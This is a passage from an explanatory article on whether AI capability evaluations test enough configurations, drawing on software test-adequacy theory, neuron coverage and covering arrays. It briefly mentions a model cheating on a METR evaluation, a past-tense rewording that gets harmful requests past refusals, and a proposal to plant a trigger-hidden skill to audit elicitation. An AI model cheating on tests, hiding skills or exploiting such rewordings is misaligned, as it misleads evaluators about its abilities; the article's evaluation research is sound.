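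For each benchmark, McFadyen and colleagues calculated how much the extra budget added beyond the usual limits in published evaluations. Where published limits varied, they used the highest as the baseline, which was already generous for the two coding benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
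| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

Larger increases in compute do not always produce larger gains. HealthBench scores hardly changed with 625 times the usual budget, while FrontierMath scores rose by nearly 12 points with ten times the usual budget, although the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. The effect of compute depends on the task, so an evaluator can't measure it on one benchmark and apply the result to another.

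The effect of a larger budget also depends on the model. Newer models reached higher scores at large budgets, mainly because they could solve harder problems and solved them more consistently. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving fairly early as the budget grew, while the newer ones generally kept improving. A test with a small budget can therefore make a new model look closer to its predecessor than it is, which is one reason to report results at several budgets.

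Splitting a model's budget across several attempts can also change its results. On Humanity's Last Exam, replacing one long attempt with ten short ones on the same total budget raised the average success rate from 41.7% to 60.6%, counting a question as solved if any attempt got it right. But on FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts. Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget, so the method that worked best for an older model may lower a newer model's score.

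Feedback made a large difference on some tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model submit more than one answer, with credit if any was correct, added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9.3 points when it was not. Testing with feedback suits hacking, where an attacker can usually see whether an attack has worked, better than biology, where somebody might need weeks in a laboratory to find out which of ten suggestions was correct.

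Only this one of the three experiments directly tested a dangerous capability. McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models tested on the security puzzles were still improving when they reached the token limit, as were three of the five tested on the simulated break-in. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low score and Claude Mythos Preview at a high one.

McFadyen and colleagues describe their results as a conservative lower bound, since a better scaffold or more tokens might have raised the scores further.

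Adding up gains from separate experiments would not show how much the changes would raise a score together. Suppose a better scaffold adds 20 points on a hacking test with a small token budget, and a larger budget adds 10 points with a basic scaffold. If the two changes don't interact, using both adds 30 points. The total would be smaller if the better scaffold helps mainly by wasting fewer tokens, because that matters less with a large budget. It would be larger if the scaffold keeps the model on track long enough to use a budget it would otherwise waste. Measuring the combined effect requires testing both changes together, which none of these three experiments did.

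## When does software testing theory call a set of tests adequate?

Evaluators can't try every configuration, and a result from one may not hold in another, so they need a rule for when to stop. Programmers have the same problem, since even a function that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, too many to test. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997), a survey of the field, begins with Edsger Dijkstra's 1972 remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Much of the theory that followed is an attempt to find out how close tests can come to showing that a program has no bugs.

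Test adequacy criteria are rules for judging whether a set of tests is sufficient. Some give a yes-or-no answer, and testers stop when it is yes. Others give a score between 0 and 1, such as the share of a program's lines that the tests have run.

### Reliable and valid criteria

Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, proposed two properties that a criterion for selecting tests should have. A criterion is *reliable* if the program either passes every test set that satisfies it or fails every one. It is *valid* if, whenever the program contains an error, at least one test set that satisfies the criterion reveals the error.

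Suppose a program should double any whole number, but the programmer has written code that squares it. The answers for 0 and 2 are right by coincidence, and all the others are wrong.

- "Test 0, 2 or both" is reliable, because the program passes every time. It is not valid, because no such test reveals the mistake.
- "Test any one number" is valid, because a tester who picks 3 gets 9 instead of 6. It is not reliable, because a tester who picks 2 sees nothing wrong.
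- "Test 3" is both.

If a criterion has both properties, a program that passes one test set satisfying the criterion must be correct. Suppose the program passed but still had an error. Validity means that some other satisfying set would reveal the error. Reliability means that the program would then fail every satisfying set, including the one it passed, which is a contradiction.

So tests can prove the absence of errors if someone can show that the criterion has both properties, but showing this is hard. The criterion "test 3" works only for this particular mistake. If the programmer had instead written code that adds 3, the program would return 6 and pass. Goodenough and Gerhart also showed by example that running every line, or even every path through a program, is usually not enough.

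Howden (1976) proved in *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy* that no effective procedure can produce conclusive tests for every program. One way to see why is to imagine a program that should print 0 for every number n. It runs another program, M, for n steps, then prints 1 if M has finished and 0 if it hasn't. This program is correct only if M never finishes. If a procedure always produced a finite, conclusive set of tests, we could run those tests to find out whether any given M ever finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every M.

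Requiring only one of the two properties doesn't help, because every criterion has at least one of them for any given program. For example, if no test set that satisfies the criterion reveals the program's error, the program passes them all, so the criterion is reliable but useless. Weyuker and Ostrand (1980), in *Theories of Program Testing and the Application of Revealing Subdomains*, suggested looking for "revealing" groups of inputs. If the program gets one input in such a group wrong, it gets all of them wrong, so one test per group is enough.

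Evaluators of AI models rely on something like this whenever they test one wording of a request and draw a conclusion about the whole topic. But nobody knows which requests belong to the same group. A model that refuses a harmful request worded in the present tense may answer the same request worded in the past tense, so even two sentences that mean almost the same thing can belong to different groups.

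### Tests of the parts and tests of the whole

Even if no practical criterion can guarantee correctness, testers can still ask which criteria are sensible. In *Axiomatizing software test data adequacy*, Weyuker (1986) listed properties that any good criterion should have and found that only two of five existing criteria had all of them.

Some of these axioms are close to common sense. Every program has an adequate set of tests, and at least one program has an adequate set that doesn't include every possible input. An empty set is never adequate, and an adequate set stays adequate when tests are added.

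According to other axioms, two programs that compute exactly the same thing may need different tests, because one may contain a special case that the other lacks. Two programs with very similar code may also need different tests. By analogy, a new model that gets the same scores as its predecessor may still need tests that the predecessor did not.

The two axioms that matter most here concern programs made of parts. According to the axiom of *anticomposition*, tests can be adequate for each of two parts but inadequate for the two together. Suppose each part has two paths, and the first part passes its output to the second. Two tests can cover both paths in each part, but only two of the four paths that the combined program may have. With ten such parts in a row, two tests might still cover every path within each part, but the whole program could have 1,024 paths.

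Conversely, under the axiom of *antidecomposition*, tests can be adequate for a whole program but inadequate for one of its parts. For example, an accounting program might use a date library only for dates in this century. Its tests could be excellent and still never give the library a date from 1900, which would matter to someone who reused the library for family trees. Similarly, OpenAI's simulated tasks for Codex may leave much of the underlying model untested.

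*Adequate Testing of Component-Based Software* (Rosenblum, 1997) defined more precisely when tests of a component are adequate for a larger program that uses it. Only the inputs that the program can send to the component are relevant, and the tests must include relevant inputs of every kind that the adequacy criterion distinguishes. Rosenblum proved that tests can be adequate for a component in general but not for the program that uses it, and vice versa.

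The map-reduce scaffold in Gringras's experiment, for example, sent its workers fragments of questions. Testing the model only on complete questions would have covered none of those fragments. Tests can miss inputs in the same way when several models work together and each receives text that another has written.

Rosenblum points out that the two axioms about parts establish only that bad cases exist, not that they are usual. Parrish and Zweben (1991), in *Analysis and refinement of software test data adequacy properties*, found that several of Weyuker's properties depend on each other, which makes them questionable as a set of basic principles. Other critics objected that the axioms cannot distinguish between most criteria. For AI evaluation, the axioms are most useful as a reason to reject the shortcut of treating good tests of a model and good tests of a scaffold as good tests of the model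 in the scaffold.

### Covering the structure of a program

The most familiar criteria are structural, which means that they count how much of the program's code the tests have run. This four-line program might belong to a scaffold. It divides a token budget among copies of a model:

```
1  workers = 0
2  if long_task and parallel_on:
3      workers = 4
4  return budget / workers
```

*Statement coverage* requires the tests to run every line. One test with a long task and parallel work switched on does this, and the program correctly returns a quarter of the budget. Coverage is 100%, but the program has a serious bug. If the task is short, the program skips line 3 and tries to divide by zero.

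*Branch coverage* requires the tests to take both routes at every decision. The tester must therefore add a case in which the condition on line 2 is false, and that case crashes the program. The programmer can fix the crash by changing the 0 on line 1 to a 1.

Suppose the programmer had also typed "or" instead of "and" on line 2. Two tests, one with both conditions true and one with both false, achieve full branch coverage, but the faulty program passes both. *Modified condition/decision coverage*, or MC/DC, also requires the tests to show that each condition can change the decision by itself. One of these tests must therefore have a long task and parallel work switched off, and on that test the faulty program uses four workers instead of one.

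Stricter criteria cost more to meet. *Autonomous Systems*, a page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes MC/DC as the key testing method for life-critical aviation software. Citing a NASA study, it says that meeting this criterion typically takes 85% to 90% or more of the software development budget. *Path coverage*, which requires tests to follow every route through the program, is often impossible. A program with a loop can have infinitely many routes, because the loop may repeat any number of times.

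These criteria have almost nothing to count in a language model, because the code that runs it performs much the same multiplications for every prompt. It executes nearly the same lines for a question about pasta as for one about nerve gas. Some models send each piece of text to one of several sub-networks, but learned numbers determine the route, so the routes do not show the model's reasoning the way "if long_task" shows a programmer's. A few prompts could therefore achieve full statement coverage and reveal very little about what the model can do.

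The scaffold is different because much of it is ordinary code with branches, so evaluators can and should apply structural criteria to it. But these criteria can't reveal code that somebody forgot to write. If a scaffold has no branch for a certain error message from a server, tests can cover every existing branch without that message ever arriving.

Structural coverage also counts a line as covered once a test has run it. That makes sense if the program does the same thing every time. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) points out that faults in machine learning may not be reproducible, so one test of a given combination may not be enough.

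### Planting faults to test the tests

Another family of criteria measures whether the tests can find planted faults. In *error seeding*, one person hides artificial bugs in a program and another looks for bugs. If the tester finds 15 of 20 planted bugs and also 6 real ones, the program probably had about 8 real bugs (6 / 0.75), so about 2 remain. This estimate assumes that real bugs are as hard to find as planted ones, but according to Zhu and colleagues, planted bugs are generally much easier to find.

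*Mutation testing* does this more systematically. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change. A mutant "dies" if some test gives a different output for it than for the original program. The score is

S = D / (M − E)

where D is the number of dead mutants, M is the total, and E is the number that can never differ from the original.

Take the repaired program, with "and" on line 2, and two tests: one with both conditions true and one with both false. Five possible mutants are:

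| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Start with 2 workers instead of 1 | Dies |
| Use 5 workers instead of 4 | Dies |
| Multiply instead of dividing | Dies |
| "or" instead of "and" | Survives |
| Swap the order of the two conditions | Can never differ |

The score is 3 / (5 − 1), or 75%. The survivor shows that the tests lack a case with only one condition true, and adding that case raises the score to 100%.

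Mutation testing assumes that competent programmers write nearly correct programs, so real bugs resemble small changes. It also assumes that tests that catch simple faults will usually catch complicated ones. Experiments have given the second assumption some support, since tests designed to kill mutants with one change also killed most mutants with two. Zhu and colleagues say that the relationship to complex real faults remains unclear.

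Neither assumption fits language models well. Nobody writes a model's numbers by hand, so a model is not a nearly correct program with a few slips in it. Changing one number among billions would usually have no visible effect and would not resemble anything that evaluators worry about.

Testing the tests is still valuable. Someone could fine-tune a copy of a model to hide a skill unless the prompt contains a certain phrase, then give it to an evaluation team that doesn't know the phrase. If the team reports that the model lacks the skill, the team's elicitation was inadequate. This would measure how often an evaluation misses a skill that is present, which most evaluations have no way to measure. As with error seeding, however, finding the skill would be less informative than missing it, because a deliberately hidden skill may be easier or harder to find than one that emerged in ordinary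 training.

### Specifications and judges

A third approach starts from the specification, the description of what the program should do. Testers list the factors that the specification mentions and the possible choices for each, and then decide which combinations to test. Zhu and colleagues describe three criteria of this kind, and the imaginary model with 12.6 billion configurations shows how much they differ:

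| Criterion | Requirement | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each choice | Every choice appears in at least one test | 10 |
| Base choice | Start from one normal setup and change one factor at a time | 50 |
| All combinations | Every combination appears | 12.6 billion |

Ammann and Offutt, who proposed the base-choice criterion in 1994, considered testing each choice ineffective and testing all combinations inefficient. Base choice looks like a good compromise, and evaluators often do something similar when they vary one thing about a standard setup. If the effects of the choices add up, its 50 tests are enough to predict the results of all other combinations, apart from random variation. Otherwise, changing one factor at a time can miss a combination that causes trouble. Covering arrays, which include every combination of choices for any few factors, require between 50 and 12.6 billion tests.

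Testers can also use a specification to decide how complicated the tests need to be. The *regularity hypothesis* is that if a program behaves correctly on all inputs up to some level of complexity, it behaves correctly on all inputs. Zhu and colleagues observe that nobody can prove this in general or confirm it by experiment, and that testers have no guidance on which level to choose.

AI evaluators make the same assumption when they test a model with up to 2 million tokens and conclude that it is safe with 50 million. This is risky because models were still improving at the token limit on McFadyen and colleagues' security puzzles.

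No one has a full specification for a general-purpose language model. Developers publish rules for how their models should behave, and evaluators can check that they have tested each rule. But a rule such as "be helpful without causing harm" does not determine the right answer to every question. For dangerous capabilities, the most important requirement is that no configuration should let anyone do a certain thing, and this requirement has no list of clauses for testers to work through.

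A specification also shows whether an output is correct. Software testers call the difficulty of deciding this the *oracle problem*. For the four-line program, anyone can work out the right answer by hand. Many hacking tests are almost as easy to judge, because the model either obtains a secret file or doesn't. A plan for making a pathogen is much harder to judge, and trying it out would be dangerous.

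Even complete coverage would show little without a dependable way to judge the results. For instance, METR could not have decided whether to count GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating as success by running more tests.

*Metamorphic testing* is a partial solution when testers don't know the right answer. They check whether several of the model's answers are consistent with each other. If a model gives opposite answers to two versions of the same question, at least one must be wrong. But a model that makes the same mistake every time will pass.

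### Testing according to use

Testers can also ignore both the code and the specification and sample tests at random from the ways people use the program. This lets them estimate how often it will fail in practice. Developers of language models have plenty of usage data to sample from.

Rare disasters need extra attention. Tsoukalas and colleagues, whose 1993 work Zhu and colleagues summarise, divided a program's inputs into groups and weighted failures by their cost:

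C = Σ cᵢ pᵢ θᵢ

Here cᵢ is the cost of a failure in group i, pᵢ is the group's share of use, and θᵢ is its failure rate. They proved that if the tests find no failures, the best plan is one where the number of tests in each group is proportional to cᵢpᵢ.

Suppose 99.9% of requests are ordinary and 0.1% concern dangerous chemistry, and that a failure does 1 unit of harm on an ordinary request and 10,000 on a chemistry request. Multiplying each share of requests by the harm per failure gives about 1 and 10, so roughly 910 of every 1,000 tests should concern chemistry, compared with one if tests were sampled in proportion to use.

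This is a sensible way to divide a testing budget, but it needs a stable estimate of how people use the model. Attackers keep changing their approach, and a new tool can create uses for which no records exist.

### Neuron coverage

Since a model's code has few informative branches, researchers looked for something inside the network that they could count instead. A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons, each of which produces a number for every input. In 2017 Pei and colleagues introduced *neuron coverage* with a testing system called DeepXplore. Its basic form is

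coverage = neurons that exceed a threshold on at least one test / all neurons

The analogy is with statement coverage. If a neuron has never become active, the tests may have missed some of the network's behaviour.

Other researchers soon proposed finer measures, such as whether a test pushes a neuron's output above its highest value on the training data. Critics questioned whether these measures were closely related to errors. Li and colleagues argued in 2019 that coverage was not correlated with a network's error rate on natural inputs and mostly responded to inputs designed to fool the network.

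Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested seven such measures on language models. They started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two kinds of copies with small changes. The changes in one kind, such as "How" to "Htow", left the model's answer the same, while those in the other, such as "medicine" to "medicwne", made it wrong. If coverage is a good guide to errors, the wrong-answer copies should add much more coverage than the harmless ones.

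Wrong-answer inputs added only 0.32% more coverage on average than harmless noise did (0.28% according to another passage in the paper). In GPT-type models, for example, harmless noise raised the share of neurons pushed beyond their training maximum by 21.8 points, and wrong-answer inputs raised it by 22.6. Many of these small differences were statistically significant, so coverage responds slightly to errors, but nearly all of the increase came from adding new text of any kind.

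Results for BERT, a small language model from 2018, are even stronger evidence against using neuron coverage as a stopping rule. The original texts, all of which BERT classified correctly, activated 100% of its neurons at the lowest threshold. A tester who stopped at full coverage would have found no errors, although small spelling changes produced thousands.

Coverage was better at measuring variety. Ren and colleagues compared varied collections of text with collections made up mostly of slightly altered copies of a few texts. The coverage measures ranked them correctly in 26 of 33 cases, or 44 of 56 with translation and summarisation included. They also correctly ranked collections by how balanced their mix of categories was in 30 of 33 cases. Such measures could help an evaluator notice that 5,000 prompts are 100 prompts repeated with minor changes.

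Coverage also helped somewhat to find errors. Random changes to texts produced 1,589 wrong answers in 10,000 attempts. Keeping and building on the changes that increased any of three coverage measures produced 2,045. Using only one of the measures produced between 1,604 and 1,815.

The models in these experiments are old and had at most 7 billion parameters, and misspelled words that confuse a text classifier are very different from dangerous capabilities. Ren and colleagues found similar results across the sizes they tried, but these may not hold for today's largest models. Still, it is hard to see why coverage would work better there. An active neuron shows that an input had some effect on the network, but not whether the answer was right or whether the model could have done something more dangerous with a debugger and a larger budget.

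### Covering the inputs instead

NIST draws a similar conclusion about self-driving cars and other autonomous systems. It says it is "far from clear" that neuron coverage is significantly related to correctness and safety. In a project summary, NIST (2022) calls statistical and structural measures "terribly inadequate" for many of the challenges in this area. NIST proposes instead measuring how well the tests cover the conditions a system may face, such as combinations of weather, light and traffic. It says this "may be the only way" to evaluate whether the tests are adequate, because structural measures do not apply to many AI components.

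Outsiders can measure input coverage without seeing inside the model. Cody and colleagues provide some evidence that it can also identify where errors are likely. They trained a network to read upright handwritten digits, then tested it on rotated ones. They described each image with four factors: the digit, whether its shape contains a closed loop, how dark it is, and which of 25 regions it falls into when another network arranges the images by similarity. They counted an image as uncovered if any two of its values never occurred together among the upright digits.

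At a rotation of 45 degrees, the network classified 49% of the covered images correctly and 18% of the uncovered ones. Across all angles, accuracy fell from 99% to 17% as the gap in coverage between upright and rotated images grew. Cody and colleagues present this as rebutting Li and colleagues' claim that coverage and error are unrelated. It is a good argument for input coverage, but not for neuron coverage, which they did not measure.

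The result also depended on the choice of factors. When Cody and colleagues left out the similarity regions, coverage no longer correlated with error, because rotation hardly changes how dark a digit is or whether it has a loop. The tests would have looked just as thorough, even though the remaining factors hardly reflected the rotation that made the images difficult.

NIST attributes a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode to a rare combination of four factors: a white truck, a bright sky behind it, the truck's height and its angle to the car. Testers could have covered that combination only if they had thought to include all four in their list of factors to vary. Evaluators of a language model can start their list with the prompt, scaffold, tools and other parts of a configuration, but they still have to decide which differences between two prompts count as different values.

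## Can a small set of tests cover every combination of a few factors?

Suppose a model misbehaves only when it has both a web browser and a large token budget. Any test with both will reveal the problem, whatever the other settings are, so an evaluator doesn't need a special test for that pair. The same test also includes many other pairs of settings.

Take three factors with two values each: a browser, a debugger and the token budget. They have eight possible combinations, but these four tests include every pair of values:

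| Test | Browser | Debugger | Token budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Small |
| 2 | Off | On | Large |
| 3 | On | Off | Large |
| 4 | On | On | Small |

Any two columns contain all four possible pairs. A table like this is a *covering array*, with one row per test and one column per factor. For k factors with v values each, a covering array has strength t if any t columns contain all vᵗ combinations of values at least once. *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) extends the definition to factors with different numbers of values. If an outcome appears only when t particular values occur together (a *t-way interaction*), an array of strength t always includes that combination.

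The guarantee covers only combinations of up to t factors. None of the four tests has the browser, the debugger and the large budget together. Swapping the two values in every column gives another array that covers all pairs and includes this combination. So two arrays with the same guarantee can find different problems.

### Why the list stays short

For any t factors, one test can include only one combination of their values, so an array needs at least vᵗ tests. Extra factors add far fewer tests. A test of 20 tools sets all of them at once, so it includes 190 pairs. A 21st tool creates new pairs to cover, but it also adds 20 pairs to every test.

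Sarkar, Colbourn and colleagues (2016), in *Partial Covering Arrays*, use random tests to put a limit on the size. If N tests choose every value at random, the average number of combinations they miss is

C(k, t) · vᵗ · (1 − 1/vᵗ)ᴺ

where C(k, t) is the number of ways to choose t factors from k. For pairs of 20 on/off tools, this is 190 × 4 × (3/4)ᴺ, which falls below one at N = 24. If random sets of 24 tests miss fewer than one pair on average, some set of 24 must miss none. Doubling the number of tools to 40 raises the answer only to 28. The size of an array grows roughly with vᵗ but only with the logarithm of k.

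Random tests are wasteful, and a careful design does better. For pairs of on/off factors, mathematicians found the exact minimum around 1970. It is the smallest n for which

C(n − 1, ⌈n/2⌉) ≥ k

This gives 4 tests for 3 factors, 8 tests for 20 and 14 tests for 1,000. Eight tests can include every pair of settings among 20 tools, even though the tools have more than a million possible subsets. Exact minimums for higher strengths are mostly unknown, but good arrays are easy to find. NIST's 2010 guide *Practical Combinatorial Testing* includes a 13-test array that covers every combination of settings for any three of ten on/off factors, and the table in Lawrence and colleagues shows that 12 tests would be enough.

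Evaluators who can tolerate a few gaps need not worry about the number of factors at all. Sarkar and colleagues prove that

vᵗ · ln(vᵗ⁻¹ / ε)

tests are enough to cover all but a share ε of the groups of t factors. For on/off tools, about 520 tests can fully cover 99% of all groups of six, whether there are 20 tools or 2,000.

### Covering arrays for 12.6 billion configurations

The imaginary model with 12.6 billion configurations has 10 prompt styles, 8 fine-tuning states, 6 compute budgets, 5 scaffolds, 5 kinds of actor and context, and 20 tools. Each of the 80 pairs of a prompt style and a fine-tuning state needs its own test, so an array that covers all pairs must have at least 80 tests. For each strength, multiplying the lengths of the longest lists gives a minimum number of tests. The last column prices each test at $85, the figure The Decoder reports for one of AISI's long hacking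 runs.

| Strength | Longest lists | Minimum tests | Cost of one run each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 10 × 8 | 80 | $6,800 |
| Triples | 10 × 8 × 6 | 480 | $40,800 |
| Four-way | 10 × 8 × 6 × 5 | 2,400 | $204,000 |
| Five-way | 10 × 8 × 6 × 5 × 5 | 12,000 | $1.02 million |
| Six-way | 10 × 8 × 6 × 5 × 5 × 2 | 24,000 | $2.04 million |

Real arrays can be larger than the minimum, especially at high strengths. Czerwonka, in *On Use of Coverage Metrics in Assessing Effectiveness of Combinatorial Test Designs*, generated arrays for a Windows file-comparison program whose 11 options have 155,520 combinations. Arrays for pairs and triples typically had 81 and 405 tests, exactly the minimum by the same calculation. Four-way arrays had about 1,250 tests against a minimum of 1,215, and five-way arrays had about 3,607 against 2,430. For the imaginary model, a six-way array might need far more than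 the minimum of 24,000 tests, because that minimum accounts for only one of the 20 tools.

The costs are also for a single task, run once with a simulated actor. Testing with real novices would cost much more. Still, even 100,000 tests would be less than a thousandth of one percent of the configurations. Adding one more tool would double the number of configurations but leave every minimum in the table unchanged.

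Covering arrays work because an interaction between a few factors can't be very rare. Even an outcome that requires one particular value from each of the five ordinary lists and one particular tool setting occurs in 1 in 24,000 configurations, or 524,288 of the 12.6 billion. Covering arrays don't help in this way with an outcome that occurs in only one configuration.

Impossible combinations, such as a novice fine-tuning a model through a website, are not a serious obstacle. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a rule excludes 2 of 36 combinations, and nine tests cover every pair of factor values that occurs in the other 34.

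### The interaction rule

A covering array is useful for safety only if the outcomes that matter depend on few factors. The main evidence that ordinary software failures do is *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, a 2004 paper by Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo. They counted how many conditions had to hold together to trigger each failure. For example, the count is two if a microwave oven fails when the power is on "High" and the time is 20 minutes.

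One of the paper's data sets covers 15 years of medical device recalls in the United States. Of 342 recalls of software-controlled devices, only 109 had enough information to count the conditions that triggered the flaw. Testing all pairs of settings would have detected 97% of the flaws in those 109. Only three needed more than two conditions, and none needed more than four.

Another came from bug reports for early versions of the Mozilla web browser and the Apache web server. One or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and no failure needed more than six. When a report did not make clear whether a condition mattered, the researchers made conservative assumptions, so some of the high counts may be overestimates.

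Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo examined 329 error reports from the development of a large NASA system for storing and analysing scientific data. According to NIST's guide, a single condition triggered 67% of these failures, two or fewer triggered 93%, and three or fewer triggered 98%.

Most failures come from one factor or two together, and progressively fewer come from three or more. NIST calls this pattern the *interaction rule*. If every failure in a system needs at most t factors, testing all t-way combinations is in a sense as good as testing everything. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes testing all four-way to six-way combinations as "effectively exhaustive", but warns that nothing guarantees finding every defect.

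The evidence probably makes failures look somewhat simpler than they are. More than two-thirds of the device recalls were excluded for lack of detail, and a failure that depends on an unusual combination of circumstances is harder to describe than one that happens whenever somebody presses a certain button. The data also include only failures that somebody noticed, and a fault that needs nine conditions might go unnoticed for years.

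Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo found no sign that developers fix the simple faults before release and leave the complicated ones. Failures in the released products needed fewer conditions than failures in the systems still under development. But testing all pairs is not always enough. On NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, it found over 80% of two kinds of bug in the planning software but only about half of the engine and interface bugs.

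### Measuring the coverage of existing tests

Testers can calculate what share of the t-way combinations an existing set of tests includes. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications*, by Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues, gives an example with four on/off factors. These form six pairs, each with four combinations of values, for a total of 24. The four tests in the example include 19 of the 24, so their pairwise coverage is 79%.

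The method grew out of work on spacecraft software. Engineers had written over 7,000 tests for each of three systems, relying on careful judgement rather than covering arrays. NIST's *Combinatorial coverage examples* (2016) gives the coverage for one system, with 82 variables, along with results from other industries:

| Tests | Pairs | Triples | Four-way | Five-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft control | 94% | 83% | 67% | 54% |
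| Train control | 83% | 55% | 32% | 18% |
| A data analytics product | 12% | 1% | Not given | Not given |

The spacecraft tests were unusually thorough, yet they left out nearly half of the five-way combinations, so the engineers had no evidence about whether the software worked in those cases. Qin and colleagues compared 295,624 sets of tests for open-source programs and found that the share of value combinations a set covered was a valid predictor of fault detection.

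Base-choice testing changes one factor of a normal setup at a time, so it misses every pair of unusual values, such as a retrained model with an unusual scaffold. By the same calculation, its 50 tests for the imaginary model include 1,476 of the 2,573 possible pairs of values, or 57%. A covering array could include all the pairs with perhaps 30 to 50 more tests.

Evaluators could publish coverage figures for tests they have already run, as long as they recorded the settings. If every test used the same scaffold out of five, for instance, the figures would show that the tests covered at most a fifth of the pairs that involve a scaffold.

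### Covering arrays and language models

Researchers have begun to use these methods on language models, mostly to vary the text of a prompt. In 2023, Garn, Kampel and Leithner took yes/no questions from a benchmark and treated each replaceable word as a factor, with its synonyms as the values. They generated a set of sentences that together included every pair of synonym choices and gave them to two early models, T5 and LLaMA. They graded the models against the original answers, which works only if a sentence keeps its meaning after several substitutions. The experiment showed that the method is practical, but not how many factors a typical failure involves.

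Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues, in *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, applied a related method to the order of multiple-choice answers in 2025. Four options have 24 possible orders. A *sequence covering array* includes every ordering of any three options, with other options allowed in between, and needs only six:

ADBC, BACD, BDCA, CABD, CDBA, DACB

Each order contains four ordered triples, and the six together contain all 24 exactly once. Chandrasekaran and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo questions from eight subjects in the original order and in these six. The model often changed its answer when the order changed, and for some questions it did so in at least half of the new versions.

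These six orders cover relative order, but they don't put every option in every position. Option A, for example, never comes third. If a model tended to overlook whichever option came third, the tests could miss the problem on every question where A was correct.

Prompts can also have optional parts. *TCARD* (2026) screened 15 optional instructions for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with exactly three in each prompt. It needed only 21 of the 455 possible combinations, each tested on 200 mathematics problems. But three instructions form only three pairs, so 21 prompts can include at most 63 of the 105 possible pairs. The design suits estimating the average effect of each instruction, but it would be a poor way to search for harmful pairs.

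*TestifAI* (2026) points out that combinatorial testing assumes most failures come from interactions between a few factors. It adds that deep learning researchers have used the method to vary inputs rather than to model how interactions affect behaviour. To check the assumption, researchers need to test every combination in a small space and then see which failures a covering array would have found.

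### A complete grid of failures

In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) did this for models that answer questions about images. They damaged each image in five ways, such as blurring it, and each question in five ways, such as adding typing errors. Each kind of damage had four strengths, which made 20 damaged versions of each image, 20 of each question and 400 combinations. They tested four open models on all of these for 1,500 questions and collected about 2.6 million answers, including those to inputs with only one part damaged or none.

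Many failures appeared only when damaged parts were combined. The model Qwen2.5-VL answered some questions correctly in the original version and in all 40 versions with one part damaged, but it got 29% of those questions wrong in at least one of the 400 combinations. For the newer Qwen3-VL, the figure was 26%. Fewer than 0.6% of the individual answers to these combinations were wrong, so the problem would have been hard to see in an average score.

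Wan and Wang then tried covering arrays with four factors: the kind and strength of the image damage, and the kind and strength of the text damage. An array with 25 tests includes every pair of values. On average, such arrays found 53% of the vulnerable questions for Qwen2.5-VL and 57% for Qwen3-VL. Trying the strongest damage first found 65% and 68% with the same number of tests. Ordering the tests based on where other models had failed found about 80% for both models.

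The arrays did poorly because many failures needed a particular kind and strength of image damage together with a particular kind and strength of text damage. When kind and strength are separate factors for both image and text, such a failure is a four-way interaction, which an array designed to cover pairs may miss. If the image version were one factor and the question version another, with 20 values each, the same failure would be a two-way interaction, but covering all pairs would take all 400 tests. The number of factors involved in a failure therefore depends partly on how the tester defines them.

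These results may not apply to dangerous capabilities. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the failures were wrong answers to harmless questions. Vulnerable questions also usually failed in several combinations, which makes them easier to find than a question that fails in only one. Even so, the results are direct evidence that testing every pair can miss nearly half of the affected cases in an AI model.

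### Few values and a known list of factors

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo's argument for testing only combinations of a few factors assumes, among other things, that each factor has a small set of discrete values. When a factor doesn't, testers divide its values into groups and assume that every value in a group has the same effect.

Tests can miss even a failure that satisfies the interaction rule because of the grouping. The Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 after a number in its software grew too large to convert. This required only a higher horizontal velocity than the earlier Ariane 4's. Testing every six-way combination using Ariane 4 speeds would not have revealed the problem.

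Prompts make this problem much worse. In Wan and Wang's experiment, even two strengths of the same kind of damage exposed different failures, partly because each strength had its own random set of changes. Adding more values would require many more tests. With 100 prompt styles instead of 10, the imaginary model would need at least 800 tests for pairs and 240,000 for six-way combinations. Even 100 styles would be a tiny sample of what people can write.

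An array also covers only the factors on the tester's list. A tester who never thought of varying grammatical tense could reach 100% coverage and still miss the trick of putting a harmful request in the past tense. Randomly varying everything not on the list would give some protection, because an unlisted factor would not keep the same value in every test.

### Outcomes that depend on order

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo also exclude software whose behaviour depends on complex sequences of events. Ordinary covering arrays determine which settings occur together but not the order in which they occur. *Ordered t-way Combinations for Testing State-based Systems* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2023) gives an example from a file system. An error occurs if one test fills a file by writing from its start and a later test tries to write at its end. The paper's six tests include every pair of settings but miss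 the error in their original order. Swapping the third and fourth tests reveals it.

They prove that tests include every ordered series of s combinations only if they contain s complete covering arrays, one after another. Covering every case of one pair followed later by another therefore takes two arrays in a row. For ordinary software this takes little extra work, because a program can keep its state from one test to the next.

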